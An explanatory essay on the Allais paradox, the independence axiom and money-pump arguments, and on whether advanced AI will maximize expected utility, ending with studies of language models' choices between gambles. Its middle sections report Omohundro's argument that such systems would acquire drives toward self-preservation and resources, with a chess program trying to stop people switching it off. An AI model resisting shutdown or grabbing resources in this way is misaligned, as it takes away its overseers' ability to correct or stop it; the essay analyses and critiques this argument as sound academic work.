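# The independence axiom, the Allais paradox and the argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility

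## The Allais paradox and the argument about advanced AI

The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles that many people make in a way no expected-utility maximizer could. The French economist Maurice Allais devised it in 1952 as an objection to expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk. Since 2007, several writers on AI risk have argued that a sufficiently capable AI will choose as the theory prescribes, because a system that chooses otherwise will needlessly lose things it values. People who choose as Allais described are the best-known exception to the theory, so they are a good test of that argument.

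The first choice is between these two options:

- A: one million for certain.
- B: an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second choice is between these:

- C: an 11% chance of one million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of five million, otherwise nothing.

Many people take A over B and then D over C. It is easy to see why. Option A makes a person rich for certain and B puts that at risk, whereas C and D will both probably pay nothing, so giving up one percentage point for five times the prize looks like a bargain. (Allais's own stakes were 100 and 500 million francs, according to Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, a history of the example.)

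Each option is a lottery, meaning a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose choices one can represent as picking the lottery with the highest probability-weighted average of some utility function. That function, u, gives each outcome a number, and the theory leaves the numbers open. With money in millions, the two popular answers require:

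A over B: u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

D over C: 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

The two results contradict each other whatever numbers u assigns, so the contradiction remains even if each extra million matters less than the one before, which is the usual explanation for caution about money. Suppose u(0) is 0 and u(1) is 1. If u(5) is below 1.1, the extra four million adds less than a tenth as much utility as the first million, and a consistent person must take both the sure million and C. If u(5) is above 1.1, they must take B and D.

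### The axioms, and the one that breaks

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility its modern foundation in an appendix to the 1947 edition of their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Instead of assuming a utility function, they started from conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries and derived the function from those. Later versions of their result usually have four conditions, or axioms:

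- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse. No prize is so good, and no disaster so bad, that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
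- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers a chance p of X and otherwise Z to the same chance p of Y and otherwise Z.

The theorem is that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when it ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale. The theorem implies nothing about what goes on inside the agent, which need not calculate anything.

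Independence is the axiom that Allais's example puts under strain. (The 1947 appendix did not even list it separately. As Mongin recounts, other theorists drew it out over the following years.) To see where the strain falls, imagine that a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles each lottery:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
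| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

On the first eleven tickets, A is the same as C, and B is the same as D. On the other 89, the two options within each choice are identical. Let L be the lottery that B and D offer on the first eleven tickets, a 10/11 chance of five million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Both choices are then between a sure million and L, with an 11% chance of receiving the one chosen. The choices differ only in the prize on the other 89 tickets, which is a million in the first choice and nothing in the second. That prize is the Z of the independence axiom, and under the axiom it should make no difference. An agent that prefers the million to L has to choose A and C, and an agent that prefers L has to choose B and D. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C violates the axiom, because their preference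 between the million and L depends on Z.

This reasoning has a small gap because it equates an 11% chance of playing L, which is a two-stage gamble, with a single-stage gamble that gives a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. An agent that refused to equate them could give Allais's answers and still satisfy independence. Mongin notes that experiments alone cannot show whether people violate independence or refuse to equate the two gambles. He adds that most theorists have attributed Allais's answers to a violation of independence, partly because this makes alternative theories easier to build.

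Allais's second kind of counterexample reduces the chance of winning in both options by the same proportion, and people switch from the safer option to the riskier one. Here Z is the outcome of winning nothing. The name "Allais preferences" covers both patterns.

### What Allais meant by it

Allais offered his example as a case where a prudent, clear-headed person would not obey expected utility theory, rather than as evidence that people are bad at following it. The background to his example was a conference in Paris in May 1952, where he argued against Leonard Savage and Paul Samuelson, the theory's leading American defenders. Hardly anyone there thought that the theory described ordinary behavior well, and Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" for that purpose. They disputed whether a rational person ought to obey it.

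Allais's first reason was that a cautious person values a guarantee. His second was that the chances in a lottery can complement each other, so the value of an 11% chance of a million can depend on whether the other 89% pays a million or nothing. This second reason directly contradicts independence. Allais thought rationality required only a consistent ordering of options, the use of objective probabilities where they exist, and respect for what economists now call stochastic dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some.

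Most economists later came to treat the paradox as evidence about how people behave, a reading that Mongin dates to a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Experiments in the late 1960s and 1970s found that between 27% and 61% of subjects violated expected utility theory. The highest figure came from Kahneman and Tversky, who had carefully tuned the amounts they used, and most of the others were below 42%.

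The older reading, that Allais preferences can be rational, is the bigger problem for the forecast that advanced AI will maximize expected utility. If Allais was right, a machine could have these preferences and be no less rational, whereas a well-built machine can simply lack them if they are a human weakness.

### The coherence argument

The case for expecting machines to lack them is the coherence argument. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, a critique, sets it out in roughly this form:

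1. Unless one can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility, the agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies. (Proponents cite theorems for this.)
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So one will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI as maximizing expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Suppose Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange. As long as she values apples, she would have done better not to trade, however much she values oranges.

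A money pump is a series of choices, known in advance, in which an agent's preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free. The choices must be known in advance because losing to someone with better information is no sign of irrationality. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full professorship. A dean who takes a $20 bribe for each change of contract can move the academic through all three jobs and back to the original one, leaving the academic $60 poorer. But an academic who foresaw all three offers would accept the first and refuse the second, so Gustafsson has to construct sequences that are harder to escape to make the case against circular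 preferences.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro first applied the argument to AI in a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco, in September 2007. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) concedes that it would be hard to show that an AI with a complicated history must obey a given list of axioms. He thinks it is more persuasive to show that an AI loses something by violating them. He therefore recast the axioms in terms of "vulnerabilities", places where a system uses up time, space, matter or energy and gets nothing it wants in return.

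Omohundro argued that self-improvement would bring an AI close to maximizing expected utility, whatever its original design. One of his examples is a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew into it for hours a day, for a month. Evolution had never corrected this flaw because the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself, he argued, will look for such flaws and remove them before circumstances expose them. He thought that expected utility theory would describe AIs much better than it describes people.

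The talk works through only the case of circular preferences. For choices under risk, where independence applies, Omohundro mentions a bookmaker who wins however the roulette wheel spins, and refers the audience to a paper for the mathematics. A month later, in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) described the expected utility theorem as showing that an agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility or be open to losing resources for no benefit. That is more than von Neumann and Morgenstern proved, because their theorem connects axioms to a utility function and does not cover losses. A separate argument is needed to show that violating each axiom exposes the agent to a loss.

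The best-known statement of the argument is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, for the explanatory website Arbital. It discusses a scaled-down version of the Allais paradox, in which people prefer a guaranteed million to a 90% chance of five million, but prefer a 45% chance of five million to a 50% chance of one million. Yudkowsky reasons that because these preferences break an axiom of expected utility, they ought to correspond to a dominated strategy somehow. He describes a sequence of offers in which the chooser pays one penny to throw a switch and another to put it back.

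He acknowledges that the essay contains intuitive demonstrations rather than proofs, and that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. He responds to the computation problem by arguing that a machine much more capable than people will make no mistakes that people can spot, so it will look coherent to them. This may be an adequate answer for slips and shortcuts, but it is much weaker for Allais preferences, which need not be slips. An agent could choose A and D openly, after full reflection, and anyone could find this out by offering it the two choices. The essay's prediction applies to such an agent only if those choices commit it to a loss.

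### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of the coherence argument often run together three claims that need different support.

One claim is that rational agents must obey the independence axiom. Allais denied this and Gustafsson defends it. Its truth does not depend on whether anyone ever builds an AI.

The claim that advanced AI will obey independence is a prediction, and it does not follow from the claim about rationality. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's work on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if agents that violate the theory can be exploited, this does not by itself drive an AI to become an expected-utility maximizer. The system would have to notice the flaw, be able to repair it, and expect the repair to be worth the trouble. The bird's flaw, for example, did no harm until the car arrived. There is also some tension within Omohundro's account. He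 expects these systems to protect their utility functions from alteration, because a changed system would act badly by its present standards. An AI with Allais preferences would have a similar reason to keep them, since a version of itself that satisfied independence would make at least one choice that it currently thinks is wrong. Whether the benefit of changing them outweighs this reason depends on how often the preferences lead to losses and how large those losses are.

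The most worrying claim is that an AI obeying independence will pursue its goals in dangerous ways. Grace (2021) reconstructs the argument for this claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, taking "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. Omohundro argued from expected utility to four "drives", toward efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity, and warned that even a chess program would try to stop people from switching it off. He allowed that explicit goals could override the drives, though with some drawbacks. To derive the drives, he also assumed that more resources would serve the system's goals, which the axioms do not imply because they put no limit on what an agent may want.

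The danger also doesn't depend on the independence axiom. A chess program with Allais preferences over how many games it wins will still prefer to stay switched on if that gives it a better chance of reaching any given number of wins. It only has to respect stochastic dominance, which Allais never questioned.

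## Whether breaking independence leaves an agent open to exploitation

Nine years before the Arbital essay, Yudkowsky (2008), in a post also titled *The Allais Paradox*, described a game in which a person with Allais preferences pays twice and gets nothing for it. It uses the scaled-down kind of example, with these two choices:

- $24,000 for certain, or a 33/34 chance of $27,000 and otherwise nothing.
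- A 34% chance of $24,000, or a 33% chance of $27,000, and otherwise nothing.

According to Yudkowsky, most people take the certain $24,000 in the first choice and the 33% chance of $27,000 in the second. But the second choice is equivalent to a 34% chance of facing the first (34% of 33/34 is 33%), so independence requires anyone who prefers the $24,000 option in the first to prefer it in the second too.

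### The switch

At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends with no prize. Otherwise the prize depends on the position of a switch at 12:05. If the switch is on "safe", the player gets $24,000. If it is on "risky", someone rolls a 34-sided die, and the player gets $27,000 unless it lands on 34. The switch starts on "safe", and the player can pay a cent to flip it before or after noon.

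Before noon, the safe setting gives a 34% chance of $24,000 and the risky setting gives a 33% chance of $27,000. The player prefers the risky setting and pays a cent to switch to it. Suppose the die then shows 12. The safe setting now gives $24,000 for certain and the risky setting gives a 33/34 chance of $27,000, so the player pays another cent to switch back. The switch is where it started and the player is two cents poorer. If the die had shown more than 34, the player would have lost one cent. Either way, the player would have done better never to touch the switch, so the strategy is dominated.

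One commenter replied that for $24,000 Yudkowsky could have their two cents. But the price could be more than a cent, because the player will pay anything up to what the difference between the two options is worth to them, which could be a lot at higher stakes. Exploiting circular preferences is still different, because the dean in Gustafsson's story could send the academic round the same three contracts indefinitely, whereas each round of Yudkowsky's game needs a new lottery with a real prize.

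### An agent that sees the pump coming

Yudkowsky's game is not yet a true money pump, because it fails against a player who knows the offers in advance. A commenter pointed out that a player who knows they will later pay to return the switch to safe can leave it there from the start and save the money. A player who predicts their own later choices and plans around them in this way is called a sophisticated chooser.

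Foresight leaves the player with the safe plan even though they ranked the risky one higher. *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a pump that exploits this. In terms of the switch, the pump starts with the switch on risky, and the player may move it to safe for free after the die roll. Before noon, someone offers to lock it on risky for a cent. The player expects that without the lock they will move the switch to safe if they get the chance, so declining means a 34% chance of $24,000. Accepting means a 33% chance of $27,000, less a cent. They prefer to accept, so they pay. But they could have had the risky plan for free by declining the lock and leaving the switch alone, which would have left them a cent richer however the dice landed.

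Buying the lock is sensible for someone who expects to move the switch. Gustafsson accepts that the purchase is sensible in a similar money pump against circular preferences, and faults the preferences rather than the purchase.

This pump requires the player to prefer the certain prize when they face that choice by itself. Yudkowsky's version includes that choice, but Allais's original version does not quite include it, since nobody asks the subjects to choose between a million and the lottery L on their own. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, gets round this by generalizing an argument that Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, published in 1968. A fair coin decides which of Allais's two choices the agent will face, and there is a small charge, say a dollar, for the option that Allais's subjects prefer. On heads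 the agent pays a dollar for A, the sure million, instead of taking B for free. On tails it pays a dollar for D instead of taking C for free. The overall chances are:

| Plan | Five million | One million | Nothing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on heads, D on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% | $1 |
| B on heads, C on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% | none |

The agent pays a dollar for odds it could have had for free. Foresight does not help, because the choice after the coin toss is the last one and there is nothing further to foresee. (The version of independence that the expected utility theorem uses takes stronger assumptions to defend, including completeness.)

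To conclude that Allais preferences are irrational, Gustafsson also relies on the principle that preferences are irrational in every situation if they force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation. Even if he is right, an AI with Allais preferences will pay for locks only if it meets people who sell them or something equivalent, such as a contract with a fee for giving up the right to withdraw.

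### Hammond's result

The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that all these pumps depend on two conditions. The first is that the agent follows through, meaning that it later carries out the plan it ranked best. The second is separability, which means that a choice at one point depends only on what can still happen from there, not on branches already closed. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 LessWrong post by the user Ihor, treats Hammond's result as the best argument for independence.

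Separability and following through on plans together imply independence. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, and that with probability p it will get to choose between them, and otherwise it will receive Z. By separability, it will choose X if it gets the choice, whatever Z is. If it follows through on the plan it ranked best, it must have ranked choosing X above choosing Y. So beforehand it preferred a chance p of X and otherwise Z to the same chance of Y and otherwise Z, as independence requires.

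An agent with Allais preferences therefore has to give up one of the two conditions. The player who throws the switch twice does not follow through on the original plan. The sophisticated chooser carries out the plan it chooses, but it ranked another plan higher, and the lock-seller charges for the difference between the two. The 2026 post originally described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps. Elliott Thornley pointed out in the comments that they can still pay for something they could have kept for free, and the author added a note accepting the correction.

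This does not defeat the post's main argument. Hammond showed that separability and following through on plans together imply independence, but an agent needs only to follow through on its plans to avoid the money pumps, so it could drop separability.

### Keeping to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen worked out this option in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. His resolute chooser picks the best overall plan at the start and carries it out without reconsidering. When the switch starts on risky, a resolute chooser with Allais preferences declines the lock. If the die then shows 12, it leaves the switch on risky because that was the plan, even though it would take $24,000 over a 33/34 chance of $27,000 if offered that as a fresh choice. It therefore gets the plan it wanted without paying anything.

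The three kinds of player do as follows in the two games:

| Player | Switch starts on safe | Switch starts on risky, with a lock for sale |
|---|---|---|
| No foresight | Pays to throw it, then pays to throw it back | Declines the lock, then moves it to safe |
| Sophisticated | Leaves it on safe | Pays for the lock |
| Resolute | Pays once and leaves it on risky | Declines the lock and leaves it on risky |

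The resolute player pays a cent in the first game, but in return it gets the risky plan, which was not available for free.

A resolute chooser also avoids exploitation in Gustafsson's coin case. Before the toss, it can see that paying for A on heads and D on tails gives the same odds as a free alternative, so it picks some other plan. This means it does not make the pair of choices that Allais's subjects make, though it still would if it faced the two choices separately, with no coin toss to plan around.

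*Money-Pump Arguments* examines six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments. Much of its case rests on a dilemma that arises once the die has shown 12. If the agent still prefers the sure $24,000, it acts against its own preference by leaving the switch on risky. If it now prefers the gamble, it escapes the pump only by giving up the preferences that resolute choice was meant to vindicate. Gustafsson writes that in this second case "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He also thinks it would be irrational for an agent to simply care about sticking to its plan, because the reasons for adopting the plan are gone by then, much as with a sunk cost.

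Thornley put the dilemma to *On The Independence Axiom*'s author, who replied that the agent's preferences were always about whole trajectories from the start, not about the moment after the roll by itself. Those preferences favor leaving the switch on risky both before and after the roll, so on this account the agent neither acts against its preferences nor changes them.

The reply is consistent, but it leaves only a limited sense in which the agent prefers the sure money. Another commenter asked in what sense such an agent prefers it, and was told that the agent would take it in a one-off choice. So two agents with identical preferences and identical options can choose differently because only one of them has just survived a die roll. Whether someone finds this absurd or reasonable depends on whether they already accept separability, so it is hard to see how either side could persuade the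 other.

This disagreement matters less for the forecast about AI than for the theory of rationality. Gustafsson argues that resolute choosers are irrational, but he does not show that they lose money. A program that computes a plan and then executes it will keep its cent, whether or not it counts as rational at 12:05. The coherence argument assumes only that advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies, and a resolute AI with Allais preferences avoids them in these games.

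The same discussion raised a practical problem: a resolute chooser needs a moment at which it fixes its plan. These examples provide one because nothing happens before the game begins. But a system that has been running for months may learn of the game only after the die has come up 12. It then has no plan to stick to, so it must either treat the choice as new or work out what it would have planned. If it had instead planned from the beginning for everything that might happen to it, the "sure million" would have been just one branch of a much larger lottery that still included its other risks. It is unclear how much of the special appeal of certainty would remain in such a plan.

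The post is less convincing about why anyone should want Allais preferences. It argues that a person whose lottery includes a large safety net can take more risk with the rest. As a commenter pointed out, Allais's subjects do the reverse. They play safe when the other 89 tickets pay a million and take the risk when those tickets pay nothing.

The post's other example comes from ergodicity economics, a program associated with the physicist Ole Peters. In this example, an agent maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth, using a formula that depends on whether gains compound or add up. The author argues that changing the formula in this way violates the independence axiom, but that the agent is safe from exploitation because it keeps to one long-run strategy. Several commenters doubted that the agent violates independence. They argued that when gains compound, it chooses just as an expected-utility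 maximizer with logarithmic utility would, and that a strategy can change with circumstances while the agent's preferences stay the same.

### Caring about what did not happen

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on decision theory and AI, reached a similar position through a different argument. In December 2022, answering the LessWrong question *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, he called expected utility maximization a mistake. He wrote that every argument for it that he knows of assumes that an agent, after observing something, stops caring about the possible worlds in which it would have observed something else. He located this assumption in Yudkowsky's Arbital essay, at the step where the chooser has seen how a coin landed and now thinks it has a 90% chance of five million. At that step, the chooser's preference reverses and it pays the second penny.

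An updateless agent instead chooses a policy, which specifies what to do after each possible observation, and follows it whatever it observes. It still learns how the coin landed and can act on that information, but it also takes into account what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

Garrabrant holds that agents which are stable under reflection will violate separability. A puzzle known on LessWrong as counterfactual mugging shows why. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, an agent that satisfies separability ignores what it could have won on heads, so it refuses. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would make itself pay. Omohundro expected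 self-improving systems to remove whatever wastes their resources, which here would mean removing separability. Such a predictor is far-fetched for people, but less so for a program whose source code others can read.

Wei Dai (2009), in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, had earlier described a case where independence does not seem to apply. Someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works, so you press C. Because you don't know whether you are the original or the copy, C looks to you like a mixture of A and B. Yet you prefer it to both, and an expected-utility maximizer can't prefer a mixture of two options to both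 of them.

"I get vaccine A" has no fixed value, because its value depends on what the other one gets. Dai notes that an agent can instead describe the outcomes globally, as "both get A" or "they get different vaccines". The choice then looks ordinary, but it no longer depends on the probability of being the original. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov argued that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, and that an agent should choose whole strategies instead of separate actions. Dai drew on this discussion when he wrote up updateless decision theory two months later.

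Neither case shows that an updateless agent will have Allais preferences. One commenter on the 2026 post objected that such an agent may seem to break independence in its individual actions but obeys the axiom when it ranks policies. For example, the agent that hands over $100 after tails does so because paying is part of the policy with the highest expected value. Dai's first version of the theory also used expected utility, though he marked this as a placeholder in cases of mathematical uncertainty.

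An agent that gives up separability can therefore either satisfy or violate independence. An updateless agent could rank its policies by expected utility, or it could give extra weight to guaranteed outcomes, as Allais did. If it ranks its policies only once and then follows the best one, an exploiter cannot take advantage of a conflict between its earlier and later preferences, so money pumps give it no reason to prefer either way of ranking.

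Competition might give agents a reason to obey independence where money pumps do not. In a comment on the post, Steven Byrnes asked whether, in a free market full of capable AIs, those that obey independence would gradually gain control of more resources. One reply was that this depends on how success is measured. If success means the expected quantity of resources, agents that maximize that quantity will do best, but a different measure would favor different agents. By the first measure, an expected-utility maximizer that is cautious about losses would also fall behind. Competition of that kind would therefore reward indifference to risk, which is a much narrower trait than obeying independence.

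## Shah's objection: maximizing expected utility does not imply having goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that even if the coherence argument works, it implies almost nothing about how an advanced AI will behave. The argument would show that one can represent every advanced AI as maximizing expected utility, but one can represent any behavior that way.

### The twitching robot

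An agent's policy is the rule that fixes what it does after each possible history, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. For any policy at all, Shah defines this utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and an agent that departs from it scores less. So the agent maximizes U perfectly, whatever it happens to do. (The construction is older than Shah's essay, and a co-author of an earlier paper that used it pointed out a wrinkle. If one departure from the policy let the agent run for longer, it might collect more points overall. Setting U to 0 forever after the first departure fixes this.)

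Shah's best-known example is a robot that only twitches, say because a random number generator drives its motors. A robot that aimed to twitch as much as possible might be dangerous, since it would have a reason to guard its power supply and stock up on spare parts. The random robot has no such aim. If it breaks down, it simply stops, and its utility function turns out to have assigned a 1 to stopping at that moment. It still maximizes expected utility, and nobody can exploit it, because it doesn't want anything.

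Shah's objection is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Their axioms restrict behavior when the same outcomes appear in several choices, because an observer can then compare what the agent did each time. If an outcome is a whole history of the universe, no outcome appears twice, and the axioms alone exclude no behavior.

Shah has another argument for the same conclusion. An AI that could predict everything in a deterministic world would be no less dangerous than one that faced uncertainty. But it would never face a lottery, so the theorem would require only that its ranking of outcomes be transitive. Transitivity alone seems unlikely to make an AI dangerous, so the danger must come from which outcomes the AI ranks highly, which the theorem does not specify.

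Shah thinks the usual worries about expected-utility maximizers are really worries about agents with goals. One such worry is that a slightly wrong utility function could lead to catastrophe. But if the function gives each history a 1 or a 0, a slight error might be giving a 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs a toe.

Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and he agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot. He also expects a system that explicitly calculates and maximizes a utility function to behave as if it had goals most of the time, because a function that someone writes into a program must be fairly simple. But these are claims about what people will build and how, and he holds that an argument for AI risk has to include them because the axioms alone do not imply that AI will have goals.

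### Redescribing the outcomes

The construction also works for an agent with Allais preferences. Let U be 1 when the agent takes A over B or D over C, and 0 when it does anything else. The agent now maximizes expected utility and breaks no axiom, because "a million, having turned down B" is a different outcome from "a million, having turned down D".

Elliott Thornley uses a less artificial version of this move to defend independence. In the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*, he points out that someone who ends up with nothing when the chance of that was only 1% may feel extra disappointment. Getting nothing and being disappointed is a different outcome from just getting nothing, so a person who takes A and D to avoid the disappointment can be rational without violating the axiom.

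The disappointment has to be quite large for this to work. Let u(0) be 0 and u(1) be 1 as before, and let d be the utility that disappointment takes away when B pays nothing:

D over C: 0.10u(5) > 0.11, so u(5) > 1.1

A over B: 0.11 > 0.10u(5) − 0.01d, so d > 10u(5) − 11

If u(5) is 1.2, d must be more than 1, so the disappointment must outweigh the benefit of winning a million. If u(5) is 1.5, d must be more than 4, so the disappointment must outweigh that benefit more than four times over. Disappointment of the required size is believable for someone who values five million only slightly more than one million, and less believable for anyone else.

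An outcome can be defined to include what another choice would have brought, as well as what the person receives. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that the Allais pattern need not violate independence under this definition, although it does when an outcome includes only what the person receives.

Redescribing outcomes also changes what counts as exploitation. Grace imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The airline has not exploited the customer, who wanted to visit Paris. Similarly, a person who pays a cent to avoid a real risk of disappointment gets something for the money.

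*On The Independence Axiom* replies that this defense makes the axiom unfalsifiable. If outcomes can include any feeling or any fact about the context, no pattern of choices can violate independence, so the axiom cannot show that anyone is irrational. If outcomes are things like money or years of life, the axiom does rule out some choices, but people who choose as Allais described violate it.

This is a fair objection to Shah's kind of utility function, which one can always construct after the fact. It is less damaging to Thornley's, because whether people feel the disappointment is a question of fact. Another commenter proposed testing this by giving the money to a charity and never telling the chooser how much it received. Anyone who still takes A and D cannot be avoiding disappointment. Thornley liked the idea and knew of no study that had tried it. One reader said they would still choose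 A and D for a charity, but would take B and D if a friend stood to win $10 or $50.

The commenter who proposed the test then worried that the answers might reflect how much good extra money does for a particular charity. That could explain why someone takes A and C, or B and D, but not A and D, because no utility function over the charity's money is consistent with that pair.

### Pressure toward coherence

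Grace's main reply to Shah is that his argument concerns what is logically possible, whereas forecasting AI requires judging what is likely. The axioms could make some behavior much more probable even if they exclude none. She also argues that an agent has to be coherent given the preferences it actually has, and that it isn't enough for an observer to invent a utility function that fits its actions.

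In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. Some utility function ranks this sequence of purchases above all others. But if the program's only goals are for its user to have a good membership and more money, both the program and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses. Grace expects the result to be a less wasteful version of the same program, not something like the twitching robot.

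It is unclear how much pressure this puts on Allais preferences. Grace accepts that an agent faces no internal pressure if it consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days, because it has no conflict to resolve. The same could be true of an agent that values a guarantee for its own sake. She also notes that the pressure has not been strong enough to make people coherent, and gives the Allais paradox as an example.

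Shah answered that Grace's argument works if one assumes that the agent cares about things and that those things are simple, but this assumes goals from the start. The two disagree less than their titles suggest. Shah doubts that intelligence by itself gives an agent goals, while Grace describes how an agent with weak or conflicting goals might come to pursue them more consistently. Shah agreed that this could happen but was unsure how strong the effect would be.

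In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that one can model anything as an expected-utility maximizer, and asks when it is a good idea to do so. The shortest program that predicts the twitching robot might just print "twitch" over and over. A program that modeled the whole world and worked out which twitch maximized some utility function would be longer and predict no better. By contrast, the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is usually to ask what would help it win. Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed when modeling it as a maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it.

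Shah replied that the same reasoning would apply to laptops. Many of his relatives understand their laptops best by treating them as if they wanted things, but that gives them no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. Another reader pointed out that the test is hard to apply to an AI that nobody has built yet, because we need to know how it behaves before we can say which model predicts it best.

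Fernandez also concedes that the details of expected utility may not matter here, and that it is probably enough if a system is best modeled as having something like preferences and a reasonably accurate picture of the world. An agent with Allais preferences could easily meet that standard.

Training may supply the premise Shah says is missing. In a later comment on Shah's essay, Yudkowsky argued that when developers grade an AI on its outcomes, they penalize strategies that end up back where they started, so training would remove any preference for one exact history of pointless trades. Another commenter answered that this is a good reason to expect an AI to care about outcomes, but that the argument for AI risk still needs such a reason. Shah has said that he became more inclined to expect goal-directed AI as reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, came to seem a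 more plausible route to powerful systems.

Training of this kind could also push an AI toward satisfying the independence axiom without any money pumps. If developers reward a system for its average score over many attempts, they favor the policy with the highest expected score. If the score is money, that policy takes B and D in Allais's choices, because B is worth 1.39 million on average. Competition for resources would favor the same indifference to risk.

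### What tests of language models show

Recent language models do often choose by expected value, at least when someone asks them about simple gambles. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens, an abstract game currency, or a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They looked for the sure amount at which each model switched. Among OpenAI's full-size models it rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. (The sure amounts went up in whole tokens, so a result near 9.5 amounts to risk neutrality.)

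*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found a similar pattern with a mixture of gains and losses. This is how often six models chose the gamble:

| Model | Gamble worth more than the sure option | Gamble worth less | Equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 54% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
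| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5 nano | 100% | 0% | 14% |

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models simply calculate the expected value. They found support for this in earlier models, which came closer to the expected value when they could write out their reasoning or were shown all the sure amounts together.

There are exceptions. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other leading models, and its answers varied more with the wording. All four frontier models the researchers tested became more cautious when the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went from being risk-neutral to giving up about 8% of a gamble's expected value for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up 10% to giving up 24%. Kimi K3 valued the token gamble at 9.60 when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a person. In some realistic scenarios where a bad result would close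 a bridge or get a bank seized, models treated the threshold for that result as a limit they must not cross, whatever the expected value.

None of this is evidence for or against independence. Caution at high stakes is compatible with expected utility, because a utility function can give less weight to each extra dollar. Since every gamble in the study has even odds, an agent with Allais preferences could also give any of these answers. Researchers have to vary the probabilities to detect those preferences.

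One study that did so, *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), gave GPT-4o gambles that Kahneman and Tversky had published in 1992, with chances from 1% to 99%. GPT-4o valued a 5% chance of $100 at $5 and a 95% chance at $95, exactly the expected values. The median human answers were $14 and $78. GPT-4o showed no sign of people's reluctance to pay nearly full price for a near-certain prize, which is closely related to their preference for A over B.

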